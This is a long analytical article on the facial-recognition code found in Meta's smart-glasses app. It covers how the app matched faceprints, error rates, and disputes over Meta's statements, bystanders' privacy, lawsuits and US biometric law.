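Buchodi found three AI models that the app had downloaded from Meta, about 100 MB in all. They worked together with a database on the phone:

1. The first model finds the faces in a picture.
2. The second crops each face and aligns it, so that the eyes and mouth end up in roughly the same place every time.
3. The third, by far the largest, turns the aligned face into a faceprint of 2,048 numbers.
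4. The app compares this faceprint with the ones in an index on the phone. Each stored faceprint points to a record with a person's name.
5. If the app finds a match, the phone shows a notification with the name. If it doesn't, the app saves the face in a folder called NameTagsPending.

The models follow published designs that other apps and academic projects also use, although Meta's faceprints are longer than those of the public version, which have 128 to 512 numbers. Buchodi points out that the models alone would prove little. The index, the names and the notification make this a recognition feature.

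The comparison in step 4 uses a standard measure called cosine similarity. A faceprint can be thought of as an arrow in a space with 2,048 dimensions, and two pictures of the same person should give arrows that point in nearly the same direction. For two faceprints a and b, the measure is:

cosine similarity = a·b / (|a||b|)

The software calculates a·b by multiplying each number in a by the number in the same position in b and adding up the results. |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. The answer is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

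If faceprints had two numbers instead of 2,048, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) would have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48, or 0.96, while (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) would have a similarity of 0. These faceprints all have a length of 1, so dividing by their lengths changes nothing. Buchodi found that Meta's code also scales faceprints to a length of 1, so each comparison takes very little computation.

Two photos of one person rarely give identical faceprints, because the light, angle and expression differ. So the software needs a threshold, a similarity score above which it treats two faces as the same person. Grother (2026), a researcher at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says in the talk *Face Recognition* that a system's owner sets the threshold to implement a policy. If a friend's face scores 0.62 against her stored faceprint, the software will name her at a threshold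 of 0.60 but not at 0.65. But the higher threshold will also reject more strangers who look like her.

The threshold matters less if someone checks the results. In a police investigation, the software may list the eight closest faces for an officer to review. Grother contrasts this with "lights out" identification, in which the system treats a match that scores above the threshold as correct. NameTag's notification gave a single name, so the wearer would have been the only person checking the match.

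### What the tests showed

WIRED, the EFF and Buchodi examined the code in different ways. WIRED reported that NameTag could capture faces through the glasses and later notify the wearer when it recognised one of them, according to Engadget's *Wired found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature*. A security researcher who reviewed the code said none of it was running or sending biometric data to Meta's servers. The EFF used static analysis, which means studying a program without running it, to confirm that the code was there.

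Buchodi ran the code twice on a 1970 portrait of the philosopher Michel Foucault. With an empty index, the app saved the face to the pending folder and showed no notification. With one faceprint loaded into the index, the phone showed the notification "Recognized Michel Foucault" and added nothing to the folder.

This is convincing evidence that the parts worked together, but almost no evidence of how accurately they identified people. The index held only one face, so the app could not mistake Foucault for someone else. The photo was a portrait, not a shot of someone walking past, and Buchodi gave it to the app directly instead of using the glasses' camera.

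The EFF also says that a researcher added a face to the database by connecting the phone to a computer, and that the glasses then detected that face when it came into view. The EFF doesn't name the researcher. It may mean Buchodi, in which case its description goes further than Buchodi's own, or someone else who carried out a more realistic test.

News outlets mostly described the code as dormant or, like Android Authority (2026), said it did not appear to be enabled. The EFF described it as "present and active, though not yet exposed to consumers". Both descriptions fit the same facts. The code worked when Buchodi called it, which is presumably what the EFF meant by "active", but nothing in the ordinary app called it, so others described it as dormant.

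"Working but switched off" describes the feature more accurately than "active" or "dormant," though it wasn't quite finished. The notification was supposed to open a screen that was missing from the app. "Active" could suggest that millions of phones were already scanning faces, and "dormant" could suggest a few abandoned fragments of code.

None of these tests showed whose faces Meta intended to put in the index, or who would add them. Foucault was in it only because Buchodi had added him. The index was in a part of the app's storage that Meta can fill remotely, through a system that synchronises data between devices. This might have been meant to restore the wearer's own list of friends on a new phone, or to let Meta supply names and faces itself. Buchodi did not see Meta do either.

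### The pending folder

When the app didn't recognise a face, it saved a cropped picture and the faceprint in a folder that survived a restart of the phone. The files were unencrypted, although the folder's settings would normally keep other apps from reading them. The app didn't save these files for faces it recognised.

The folder's name suggests that it holds faces that haven't been named yet, and there is a fairly innocent reason to have one. Earlier versions of the app included a "Connections" menu, which, Engadget reports, suggested that users "remember the people you met". To ask the wearer in the evening who they talked to at lunch, the app would have to keep the faces until then.

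In Buchodi's test, the only condition for saving a face was that the index did not contain it. Under that rule, a wearer walking through a railway station would save the faces of hundreds of strangers. A finished product might have saved only the faces of people the wearer talked to, or deleted the saved faces every night. Storage space would have been little reason to do either, since 500 faceprints take up only about 4 MB, not counting the pictures.

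The folder could also be used to identify people months after the wearer walked past them. The saved faceprints have the same format as those in the index, so once the app had a name for a face, it could search the folder for earlier sightings of that person. Buchodi observes that this is exactly the data someone would collect for that purpose, though that doesn't prove Meta had it in mind. A promise to discard raw footage would not obviously cover the saved faceprints.

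### Whose faces the glasses could hold

Adding someone's faceprint to the index is called enrolling them. The glasses could name people in roughly four groups, depending on who is enrolled.

| Whom the glasses could name | Likely source of the faces | Basis for the option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People the wearer has met | The wearer, one person at a time | Bosworth's description and the "Connections" menu |
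| The wearer's contacts on Meta's services | Photos on those services | New York Times report |
| Anyone with a public account | Public photos on Instagram or a similar site | New York Times report |
| Anyone with a photo on the public web | A face search engine | The Harvard students' demonstration |

According to MacRumors (2026), the feature reportedly wouldn't let wearers look up just anyone. No report attributes the widest option to Meta.

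The choice matters more than any other detail of the design, but even the narrowest option doesn't guarantee consent. A wearer can enroll anyone they have met, including a former partner, without asking that person. The software would do little to help a sighted stalker who already knows the person's face, unless it scanned continuously and alerted him when he had overlooked them.

Contacts have at least agreed to some connection with the wearer, but not to being identified by the wearer's glasses. Someone who accepted a friend request from a classmate ten years ago probably didn't expect the classmate's glasses to identify them at an airport. A wearer may also have hundreds of contacts they would struggle to recognise, which would make the feature more useful to the wearer but also more surprising to the contacts.

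If the feature covered people with public accounts, the wearer could learn a stranger's name. Meta has the photos and much of the expertise needed for this. Meta's *How we are using facial recognition technology on images* explains that the company already uses facial recognition to find scams that misuse pictures of public figures and to confirm the identity of users who have lost access to their accounts. Facebook also used it to suggest tags for people in photos until 2021.

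Storage would be an obstacle to recognising everyone with a public account entirely on the phone. Each of Meta's faceprints is 8,192 bytes, so 1,000 would need about 8 MB and 100,000 about 0.8 GB, which a modern phone could store. Ten million would need 82 GB. The glasses would therefore probably have to send faceprints to a server, or Meta would have to choose a smaller set for each phone, such as people who live nearby. Meta told Engadget that it was "not building a central face database". If that remains true, recognising people from their public accounts would be much harder.

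### The Rank One licence, the patent and PimEyes

A licence in the app seems to point to a large set of faces. WIRED found that Meta had licensed software from Rank One Computing, now called ROC, for up to 10 million faceprints, according to The Next Web's *Meta face recognition for its glasses came from a Pentagon contractor*. The ROC software was in the app alongside Meta's own system, but Meta never switched it on for users.

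Governments provide about 80% of ROC's revenue, according to Biometric Update's *Meta licensed ROC facial recognition, liveness for smart glasses project*. The US Marshals Service reportedly uses ROC's technology to confirm prisoners' identities, and ROC developed long-range facial recognition for US Special Operations Command. Neither Meta nor ROC has commented on their relationship.

The licence's limit of 10 million people doesn't show that Meta planned to identify strangers, even though nobody meets that many people. Meta may have bought a standard package, or wanted ROC's software as a benchmark for its own, which could require a large test set. Ten million is also far too few to cover all of Instagram's users. ROC's software could probably handle that many faces, though. ROC (2025) says its software searched 12 million faces in 1.45 seconds on modest hardware in a NIST test.

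The licence also included liveness detection, which checks that a camera is pointed at a real person and not a photo or mask. This would be of little use to a wearer who can see the person in front of them. It would be more useful if people enrolled themselves by taking a selfie, because it would stop someone from enrolling with another person's photo. The licence is therefore weak evidence for several plans, including one based on consent.

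The August patent application for a highlight reel describes a different use of recognition. Cox reports that the system would make a video clip whenever someone it had recognised did something, such as picking up an object or walking around.

The patent's example is a dinner party where the host knows everyone, so a small index would be enough. But recognition would now help decide what to film as well as look up forgotten names, so it would have to run throughout the evening. A guest whom the host had not enrolled would probably appear in fewer clips, but the software would still have to scan that guest's face to check for a match.

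The Harvard students who identified strangers in 2024 used the search engine PimEyes and needed no index on the phone or help from Meta. Grother lists PimEyes as one of several public face search sites, so even a strict limit on NameTag would not stop a determined wearer from identifying strangers.

### Why a longer list means more wrong names

The size of the index also affects how often the glasses would be wrong. Suppose a wearer passes 500 people in a day, of whom 5 are enrolled. Suppose also that the software recognizes 95% of enrolled faces, and that each comparison between two different people has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a false match.

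These rates are illustrative, but Grother says Apple claims roughly the same one-in-a-million rate for Face ID, its system for unlocking phones. But a phone compares a face with one owner, or perhaps two, while the glasses would compare each passer-by with everyone in the index.

The software would catch 4.75 of the 5 enrolled people on an average day. With 1,000 people in the index, each of the 495 strangers would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false match, which gives about 0.5 false alerts a day. About 91% of alerts (4.75 out of 5.25) would therefore be correct. With 100,000 people in the index, each stranger would have almost a one-in-ten chance of a false match, and only about 9% of alerts would be correct.

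| People in the index | Correct alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 4.75 | 0.05 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 4.75 | 0.5 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 4.75 | 4.9 | 49% |
| 100,000 | 4.75 | 47 | 9% |
| 10 million | 4.75 | 495 | 1% |

The table allows at most one alert for each stranger. In the last row, practically every stranger gets someone else's name.

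The example makes large indexes look a bit worse than they should, because it assumes that the wearer meets only 5 enrolled people however many there are. If the 100,000 enrolled people all lived in the wearer's own city, perhaps 50 of the 500 passers-by would be enrolled. Slightly over half of the alerts would then be correct, which is much better than 9% but still poor for a feature meant to identify people.

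A stricter threshold would help more. If the chance of a false match fell to one in 100 million, an index of 100,000 would do as well as the index of 1,000 in the table, assuming the software still recognized 95% of enrolled faces. In practice, it would probably miss more of them.

The consequences of an error depend on the index too. A sighted wearer can usually tell when the glasses give a stranger the name of an old friend. Grother notes that people may still do better than software with faces they know well, but software is far better with unfamiliar ones. A wearer looking at a stranger with a public account would have little reason to doubt the name, and a blind wearer couldn't check either kind of alert by sight.

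### What NIST's tests add

NIST runs the best-known independent tests of facial recognition, and leading algorithms do very well in them on good photographs. In its July 2024 results, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, according to ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). Algorithms have improved since. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French company, says it came first in most of the latest tests, including a search of 12 million mugshots, and cut its errors in the visa and border test by more than 40% from its 2025 entry. Its August announcement doesn't give the error rates themselves.

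These systems must produce far fewer false matches than the example assumes. At one false match per million comparisons, each search of 12 million faces would return about 12 wrong people, and the results would be useless without a human reviewer. In a talk at a NIST conference, ROC argued that one in a million may no longer be strict enough for tests, and suggested one in 10 million or one in 100 million. The table may therefore overstate the false matches from a leading algorithm working with clear, front-facing photos.

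NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributed its low error rates to mostly excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. Glasses would rarely get such photos. NIST's *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects* found it much more difficult to recognize people in video when they weren't cooperating with the camera, although the algorithms in that study date from 2015. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* is a newer test of whether algorithms can "correctly identify or ignore" people in video, which is close to what NameTag would have to do on a street.

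Facial recognition software has become much better at matching difficult photos. Grother put a 2004 portrait of himself among portraits of 12 million other people and searched for it using other pictures of himself. Recent algorithms found him with high scores from a picture with a shadow on his face and from one with his head turned 90 degrees, but missed him with others. The test involved only one man, though, and the portrait they had to match was good.

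Movement, poor light and a turned head mainly make the software miss people. If it caught 60% of enrolled faces instead of 95%, the wearer in the example would get 3 correct alerts a day instead of 4.75 from the index of 1,000. The share of alerts that were correct would fall only from 91% to 86% if the rate of false matches stayed the same.

Bad pictures can also increase false matches. Grother shows two different people getting a high similarity score when one picture is only 32 by 24 pixels, and reports that both kinds of error rise as the head turns further from the camera. A person across the road might take up very few pixels. A low-resolution camera could help glasses run all day on a small battery, but it would make this problem worse. The software could refuse to compare very small faces, but it would then fail to recognize friends until they came closer.

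Old photos are another problem, particularly for people enrolled when they were young. In a NIST test of a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI, which sells face search to the police, photos of the youngest teenage group taken ten years earlier led to miss rates of 15.5% for girls and 22.3% for boys. Recognition worked best for people enrolled between the ages of 30 and 60.

### Who gets the wrong name

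False matches are more likely for some groups than others. Grother reports how often one algorithm falsely matched pairs of men aged 20 to 35, using the same threshold throughout. The chance was about 1 in 24,000 for two men born in Poland and about 1 in 1,550 for two men born in Ghana. When one man was born in Poland and the other in Ghana, it was about one in a million or less.

The gap can be larger in searches of a whole database. In another of Grother's examples, the owner sets the threshold so that, overall, about 1 in 500 searches for people who aren't in the database returns a false match. The rate was about 1 in 16 for East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 for East European men. The gap varies by algorithm, and IDEMIA Public Security says its own is in the top tier for fairness on false matches. No published test appears to have measured NameTag's error rates for any group.

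The false match rate is about fifteen times as high for the Ghanaian-born pairs as for the Polish-born pairs. If the rate in the example rose by that much, an index of 1,000 would produce about 7 false alerts a day instead of 0.5, and only 39% of alerts would be correct. A reviewer in Accra could therefore find the same product much less reliable than a reviewer in Warsaw would.

Averaging over random pairs of people would also make the glasses look more accurate than they would be in daily life. The people a wearer knows tend to be similar in age and ethnic background to the others the wearer meets, and false matches are more common within such groups. The problem is worse with relatives, and a wearer who has enrolled a friend may well meet her sister. Software struggles to tell identical twins apart, and Apple warns that siblings who look alike raise the chance of an error with Face ID.

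Grother's talk includes the cases of Robert Williams and Nijeer Parks, whom American police wrongly arrested after face searches. Police are supposed to treat a match as a lead and investigate further. A wearer who got an alert on the street would have no such procedure to follow, and might have only a few seconds to decide whether to say hello, walk away or confront the person.

### Can recognition be limited to people who agreed?

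Meta could limit the index to people who had enrolled themselves on their own phones, with a liveness check to stop anyone from enrolling another person. But the glasses would still have to scan everyone in view to find out who had enrolled. In the example, they would compute faceprints of 495 people who had not consented in order to recognise the 5 who had enrolled.

Errors would further affect some of those 495 people, because a false match would label somebody who had never heard of the feature with a consenting person's name. With an index of 100 people and the example's error rates, this would happen about once every 20 days, so a small index would keep the problem manageable but not remove it.

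It is much easier to control what happens after the comparison. The app could delete an unmatched faceprint immediately, without writing it to storage. This would be much better than the pending folder, which kept the very faces that a consent rule ought to protect. But immediate deletion would not settle whether it is lawful to make a faceprint, even for a fraction of a second.

The glasses could also scan for faces only when the wearer asked who someone was, so most people the wearer passed would never be scanned. A blind person who wants to know who is in a room would still need the software to check everyone there, but scanning once on arrival would be less intrusive than scanning all evening.

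In a more ambitious design, the phones of people who had agreed to be recognized could send a short-range signal that only their friends' phones could interpret. The glasses would search for a face only when an enrolled friend was nearby, so most strangers would not be scanned on most days. This would also reduce false matches, because the software would compare each face with one or two people instead of a thousand. The glasses would still scan strangers standing near the friend, and they would miss a friend who had left their phone at home.

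In some cases the signal would make the faceprint unnecessary. A blind wearer could learn from it that Anna and Tom were in the room without the glasses scanning anyone, which is a large part of what Bosworth says blind people ask for. But a veteran with a brain injury who needs to know which person at the table is Anna would still need the glasses to scan Anna's face, and probably the faces of the people sitting next to her.

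## How far Meta's assurances can be relied on

A design that immediately deletes a stranger's faceprint protects bystanders only if Meta builds it as described and doesn't change it later. Outsiders can't check most of this, so they have to decide how far to trust Meta's statements. Most of the company's statements since 2021 have been defensible if read literally, but several gave people the wrong idea about how far its facial recognition work had gone or who might see pictures taken with the glasses.

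### What Meta promised in 2021

In November 2021 Meta announced that Facebook would stop recognising people in photos and delete more than a billion people's faceprints. *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition* (Pesenti, 2021) described this as a "company-wide move away from this kind of broad identification". Many people took it to mean that Meta had given up facial recognition for good.

Pesenti, then Meta's vice president for AI, did not promise that the shutdown would be permanent. He wrote that facial recognition could be particularly valuable when it ran on a person's own device, and that Meta would keep exploring this for future products. Joseph Jerome, who used to work at Reality Labs, Meta's hardware division, has said that people inside the company did not see the shutdown as permanent. His account is supported by a Washington Post story, as summarized by IAPP, an association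 of privacy professionals. According to the summary, Andrew Bosworth, who was about to become chief technology officer, argued against dropping the technology altogether.

NameTag therefore didn't break a promise never to return to facial recognition. But it is harder to reconcile with Pesenti's other statements that Meta would "continue to be public about intended use" if it applied such technology again, and that the technology's role in society "needs to be debated in the open".

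### The memo about timing

In May 2025, staff at Reality Labs wrote in an internal document about releasing NameTag that Meta would "launch during a dynamic political environment", when many of the campaign groups likely to oppose the feature would be busy with other matters. The New York Times described the document on 13 February 2026 in a story republished by the Oman Observer as *Meta to add facial recognition technology to its smart glasses* (2026).

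This document is the most damaging evidence about Meta's good faith, because it describes a plan to avoid the kind of open debate that Pesenti had called for. But it is only one document from one division, and the published quotations don't show that Mark Zuckerberg approved the reasoning. In the same document, the division acknowledged that the feature carried "safety and privacy risks". Meta has not launched the feature.

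Meta planned to offer NameTag first to people attending a conference for the blind, and then to the general public, but did not do so in 2025. Critics suspect Meta meant to use blind people to make the feature look more acceptable, but there is also evidence of real interest. Mike Buckley, chief executive of the accessibility technology company Be My Eyes, told the newspaper he had talked with Meta "for a year" about glasses that recognise faces for people with little or no sight. Mark Riccobono, president of the National Federation of the Blind, knew of no specific plan for his group's July 2026 conference but said he would support one.

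Both motives could have been present. Three people involved in the plans said Zuckerberg wanted facial recognition to set the glasses apart from rivals and make the assistant more useful. These are ordinary commercial reasons that apply to all customers.

### What Meta said while the code was in the app

The table compares Meta's statements in 2026 with what outsiders reported, then or later.

| Date | Meta's statement | What outsiders reported |
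| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 February | "still thinking through options" | The companion app had contained NameTag code since January |
| April | Any launch would follow "a very thoughtful approach" | The core components were in the app by May at the latest |
| 4 June | "The feature doesn't exist!" | Buchodi had run the code on a test photo |
| 8 June | "No final decision has been made on what to do here, if anything" | Meta had removed the code on 5 June, the day after WIRED's report |
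| 23 June | Recognition was not in active development (a paraphrase) | Meta had been building NameTag since early 2025 |
| Mid-July | Meta was not building a central database of faces | Meta's servers could add faces to the index on a phone |

Meta's February statement that it was thinking through options is consistent with the code, since a company can build something before deciding whether to sell it. How misleading the statement was depends partly on how much Meta had already built. WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses*, the first report, dates the core components to January. In July, WIRED wrote more cautiously that NameTag code had appeared in January and that the core components were present by May. Either way, someone who read the statement in February would probably not have guessed that any of the code was already on their phone.

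Meta's April promise of a thoughtful approach is too vague to test. It also concerned a launch, which has not happened.

Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, made the 4 June statement on X to explain why Meta hadn't answered WIRED's questions about how the feature would work. "How could we?" he wrote. The statement is true only if a feature doesn't exist until customers can use it. Five weeks later Bosworth explained on a podcast whom the glasses would name and when, and called it "a NameTags feature". When WIRED asked about the contradiction, Meta spokesperson Ryan Daniels said there was none, because Bosworth had said only that it "would" be a good feature. That is a fair point about whether Meta had decided to launch NameTag, but it doesn't explain why the company couldn't describe the design in June.

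Bosworth's description was also narrower than the plans in the February story, whose sources said facial recognition would be a key part of super sensing. For example, the glasses might remind the wearer of a task when a colleague came into view, which would require the software to look for faces without a request from the wearer.

The statement of 23 June is the hardest to defend. According to MacRumors, Meta said it had explored recognising people the wearer knows but had not put the feature into active development. Meta may use "active development" to mean a particular stage of its planning, but most people would apply the phrase to more than a year of work that produced a functioning system. WIRED's *Meta Tapped a Pentagon Supplier to Prototype Face Recognition for Its Glasses* reports that Meta's licence for Rank One's facial recognition software was also still active that month. Meta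 would not tell WIRED why it had bought the licence.

### Meta's defence, and the removal

Meta has a reasonable defence of the code itself. Software companies often ship unfinished features switched off, so that staff can test them in the real app and later turn them on remotely. Many of these features never reach customers. WIRED itself reports that no facial recognition system for the glasses was ever active for users.

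Stone and Bosworth accused WIRED of dishonesty. Stone complained that the story didn't make clear the feature was unreleased, although WIRED says it used that word in the first full sentence. Meta did not answer when WIRED asked what else was misleading.

The 5 June update removed the facial recognition software, the alert for a recognised person and the folder for unrecognised faces. WIRED found a few fragments left, including a label in an internal debugging menu and a dead link. Stone told WIRED on 8 June that the work was purely exploratory and that Meta had made no final decision, according to Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code* (2026).

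Constantin notes that Meta denied any connection between the timing of the removal and WIRED's report. A coincidence is not very likely, because the version Meta published on the day of the report still contained several code libraries named for facial recognition and the next day's version had none. It is possible, though, since companies prepare app updates in advance. Meta could show that the timing was a coincidence by releasing an internal record from before 4 June that scheduled the removal.

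Meta has removed the code, but the EFF says the company refused to say what it did with any faces it collected during internal testing, or whether it plans to bring NameTag back.

### How "no central database" can be true

Daniels told WIRED that NameTag was "distinct from connecting glasses to a central database of people in the world", and that Meta was not building such a capability. This can be true even though Meta's servers could supply the faces on each phone.

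With a central database, the glasses would send a stranger's face to Meta's servers, which would search one large collection and return a name. NameTag did the search on the phone, so the stranger's face didn't have to leave it, but Meta could send faceprints and names to the phone.

Suppose Meta sent each wearer's phone the faceprints of 400 contacts. A million wearers' phones would then hold 400 million faceprints, many of them duplicates. Each phone could be used to identify only its own 400 people, and the glasses would have no central collection to search. Meta's statement would be true, even though Meta had chosen which faceprints went on each phone.

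If each phone stored a list of faceprints for only the wearer's contacts, other bystanders would stay anonymous, and a thief who broke into one phone would get 400 faceprints instead of hundreds of millions. However, Meta could make the lists longer without changing the basic design.

The statement also doesn't specify where the 400 faceprints would come from. Meta could compute them from profile photos, send them out and delete its own copies. If it kept the copies to reuse for other wearers, it would have a central database in the ordinary sense, even if no glasses ever searched it. If the wearer made the list and Meta's servers only passed it along, Meta could encrypt it so that its own staff couldn't read it.

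In June WIRED asked Meta whether it had already created the database of face profiles that NameTag used, and whether data about unrecognised people would ever go back to Meta's servers. Meta declined to answer. Meta has denied that there is a central database, but WIRED, its main critic, pointed out in July that it had never claimed there was one. Keeping faceprints on the user's device may also help Meta legally, because some American courts have treated faceprints stored that way more leniently.

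### Private unless shared

Meta's main promise about footage is that only the wearer can see their photos and videos unless they choose to share them. This comes from the Japanese version of Meta's July answers to common questions, where the examples of sharing include sending a picture to a friend, posting it on social media and using it in Meta AI.

The last example makes the promise much weaker than it sounds. Someone who asks the assistant what a sign says probably thinks they are using a tool, not sharing a picture with a company and its contractors. Meta's terms of service allow "automated or manual (human) review" of what people send to its AI, but Tom's Guide's *Meta sued over smart glasses privacy claims* notes that most users have never read the terms.

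In February 2026 two Swedish newspapers, Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten, reported what this review could involve. They interviewed workers at Sama, a company in Nairobi that labelled images for Meta. The workers described seeing bank card details and people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. They also saw footage from bedrooms where the wearer had put the glasses down without turning them off. One worker said of the people in the videos, "I don't think they know, because if they knew they wouldn't be recording."

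The camera needs a command to start, but in Live AI mode a session continues between questions, which is a likely explanation for the bedroom footage. Meta's brief reply to the newspapers was about how it handles media "when live AI is being used". If wearers already forget that a session is running, they would probably forget much more often with glasses that sensed all day.

Meta told the BBC that contractors sometimes review material people share with Meta AI to improve the product, and that it filters the material first, for example by blurring faces. *Meta AI Glasses Footage Reviewed by Humans, Including Intimate Moments* (Ticong, 2026) reports that sources in the investigation said the filtering sometimes failed. Former Meta employees gave difficult lighting as one cause, according to Tom's Guide. Without an error rate from Meta or anyone else, it is impossible to know whether reviewers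 saw unblurred faces rarely or routinely. Even when it works, face blurring does not hide naked bodies or bank cards.

Meta doesn't dispute that people review some of the footage. The argument is about whether its advertising hid this and whether anyone agreed to it.

### The lawsuits over human review

A lawsuit filed in federal court in California in March 2026 contrasts the human review with Meta's slogan "designed for privacy, controlled by you". On 31 August the plaintiffs amended their complaint to include people who had never worn the glasses but appeared in the footage. *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026) quotes their argument that even a bystander who agrees to be filmed "cannot have consented to the mass amalgamation of their data". The bystanders' claim is the stronger half of the case, at least morally, because they accepted no terms at all, whereas wearers accepted terms that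 mention human review, even if few people read them. Meta told Fortune that it disagrees with the allegations and will fight them.

By mid-September, more than 70 people were suing Meta over intimate or sensitive images, in what The News International's *Meta faces lawsuit over Ray-Ban glasses and privacy concerns* (2026) describes as a new lawsuit. MediaPost's *Lawsuits Mount Over Meta's Smart Glasses* (2026) reports a handful of suits in all. Sellers's *New Meta smart glasses class action could test where privacy claims land* (2026) describes a 230-page complaint alleging wiretapping and a defective product.

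The litigation over human review is now a consolidated case with a proposed class of bystanders, according to Law360's *Meta Smart Glasses Suit Will Test Privacy Law For Bystanders*. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether Meta misled anyone, so the plaintiffs' claims that Meta stored private videos secretly and trained AI models on them remain allegations.

Law360's *Meta Glasses Record Convos Without Being Asked, Suit Says* reports on a separate proposed class action about the microphones, in which a wearer alleges that the glasses recorded several of his conversations when he had not said the trigger words. Such recordings could be accidental, because voice assistants sometimes mistake other speech for their wake words. They would still matter to the people talking, particularly because Meta changed how it stores voice recordings.

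### Assurances that Meta later changed

In April 2025 Meta removed the option that let wearers stop it from storing voice recordings that begin with "Hey Meta". Tom's Guide reports that the company now keeps these recordings on its servers by default, for up to a year, to improve its AI products. Wearers can delete recordings one at a time or turn off "Hey Meta", but they can't use the voice assistant without having their recordings stored.

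The change applied to glasses people already owned, so someone who bought a pair in 2024 partly for that option lost it. Meta could also remove a future setting for continuous sensing, such as one that kept descriptions of the wearer's day on their phone.

Meta's assurance about the recording light may not last either. After the Harvard students' demonstration in 2024, Meta stressed the white light "that indicates to people that the user is recording". By February 2026 Zuckerberg had reportedly questioned whether super-sensing glasses should keep that light on or use some other signal.

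Meta has also loosened one of its internal checks. Under a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, it agreed to review every new or modified product for privacy risks. The New York Times reported that in January 2025 Meta gave privacy teams less influence over launches and limited how long a review could take. In a recording the newspaper obtained, Andie Millan, a director of risk review at Reality Labs, told staff that the changes would "push the bounds" of the agreement. "Mark wants to push on it a little bit," she said. Her remarks don't prove that Meta broke the agreement, but they are a good reason not to rely on internal review alone.

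### How outsiders could check

The difficulty of verifying Meta's assurances came up as soon as the company announced the 2021 shutdown. *Facebook (Meta) is strengthening, not dumping facial recognition* (Mind Matters, 2021) quotes a Facebook whistleblower who asked, "When they say we've got rid of this, what does that actually mean?" She wanted more transparency so that people could see whether the company followed through.

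Meta could start by publishing the design of a feature before launch. For NameTag, it would state who can add a face, where the faceprints come from, how long the phone keeps an unmatched faceprint and what Meta's servers receive. Researchers could then look for weaknesses, and a false statement would be much easier to identify than a broken promise to be thoughtful. However, publishing a design wouldn't prove that the product matches it.

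Inspecting the code is the best way to check what the app does, and it has already worked without Meta's help. WIRED, the EFF and Buchodi showed that the app contained a working recognition system, and WIRED and the EFF confirmed that nearly all of it was later gone. Inspectors can also check whether a phone sends data while the app runs. But they can't see what happens on Meta's servers, and they couldn't tell whose faces Meta meant to put in the index. Their findings apply only to the version they inspected, and Meta can release a new one at any time.

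Meta's promise to discard raw footage after continuous sensing would need an independent audit if any of the processing took place on a server. Auditors with access to Meta's systems could send in test images, look for copies after the promised deletion time, and compare what contractors receive with what the filter should have removed. They could measure how often face blurring fails, which nobody outside Meta can do now. They could also check whether Meta holds a collection of faceprints that it doesn't call a central database.

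Even a good audit could show only that the auditors found no copy in the systems they examined, and one could still exist elsewhere. Its value would depend on who chose the auditors, whether they could arrive unannounced and whether they could publish a bad result. Meta would also have to let them return after important updates, which could make the earlier findings out of date.

The lawsuits may reveal information that Meta would not volunteer. If the human-review case survives long enough, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents and question employees under oath about the filtering and the training of AI models. That evidence would mainly cover what has already happened, however, and the parties could settle before much became public.

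Some of Meta's assurances require very little trust. Its new audio-only glasses have no camera, so no software update can make them take pictures. Meta deserves some credit for offering them, whatever its reasons. The glasses still have microphones, so a buyer would have to rely on Meta's word about what happens to the sound.

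## What the law already forbids

The law could protect bystanders without requiring anyone to trust Meta, but commentators disagree about whether it does. SmarterArticles' *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026) is subtitled "No Law Protects Bystanders". Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses* that existing laws can deal with most of the concerns. Ambrose works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank.

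The café meeting between the wearer and Priya is a good test of both claims. This time a stranger, Maria, is at the next table, talking to a friend. The glasses transcribe what they hear and take a photo every five seconds. NameTag is running too, so the phone turns Maria's face into a faceprint, finds no match and saves it. (No glasses on sale do all of this.)

Maria has the least legal protection against the photo. In most of the United States, people may photograph strangers in places open to the public. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on wearable cameras in September 2026, he pointed to existing laws against recording people where they reasonably expect privacy (Sataua, 2026, *Newsom agrees smart glasses need privacy rules*). Maria probably can't reasonably expect privacy at a table in a busy café. The law is stricter about measuring her face and listening to her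 conversation.

### Faceprints in Illinois and Texas

Illinois has the best-known American law on faceprints, the Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, or BIPA. Before a company collects someone's faceprint, it must tell them in writing that it is doing so, why, and how long it will keep the data, and it must get a written release from them. A company that possesses faceprints must publish a schedule for destroying each one within three years of its last contact with the person.

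BIPA exempts ordinary photographs, including the photo of Maria, but covers scans of the shape of a face, which probably include her faceprint. If BIPA applies to NameTag, requiring a written release would come close to banning its use around strangers.

Unlike most privacy laws, BIPA lets people sue for fixed sums of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Companies used to risk paying for every scan. In 2024 Illinois limited damages to one recovery per person, and in April 2026 a federal appeals court applied that limit to cases already pending (Sidley, *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively*, 2026).

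The change matters a great deal for continuous sensing. If the software scanned Maria's face in all 360 photos from the half-hour meeting, damages counted per scan could reach $360,000 at the lower rate. Now she could recover $1,000 or $5,000 in total. A company that scanned a million people in Illinois could still owe at least $1 billion.

The Texas act, which dates from 2009, forbids anyone to capture a record of a person's face geometry for a commercial purpose without informing them and getting their consent. The consent needn't be in writing. The penalty can reach $25,000 per violation, but only the state's attorney general can sue, so Maria would depend on that office to bring a case. The act presumably wouldn't cover a wearer who only wanted to know her name, because that isn't a commercial purpose.

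Dozens of other states treat biometric data as sensitive and require safeguards such as affirmative consent, according to the EFF. Few give individuals a right to sue comparable to Illinois's.

### What photo tagging cost Meta

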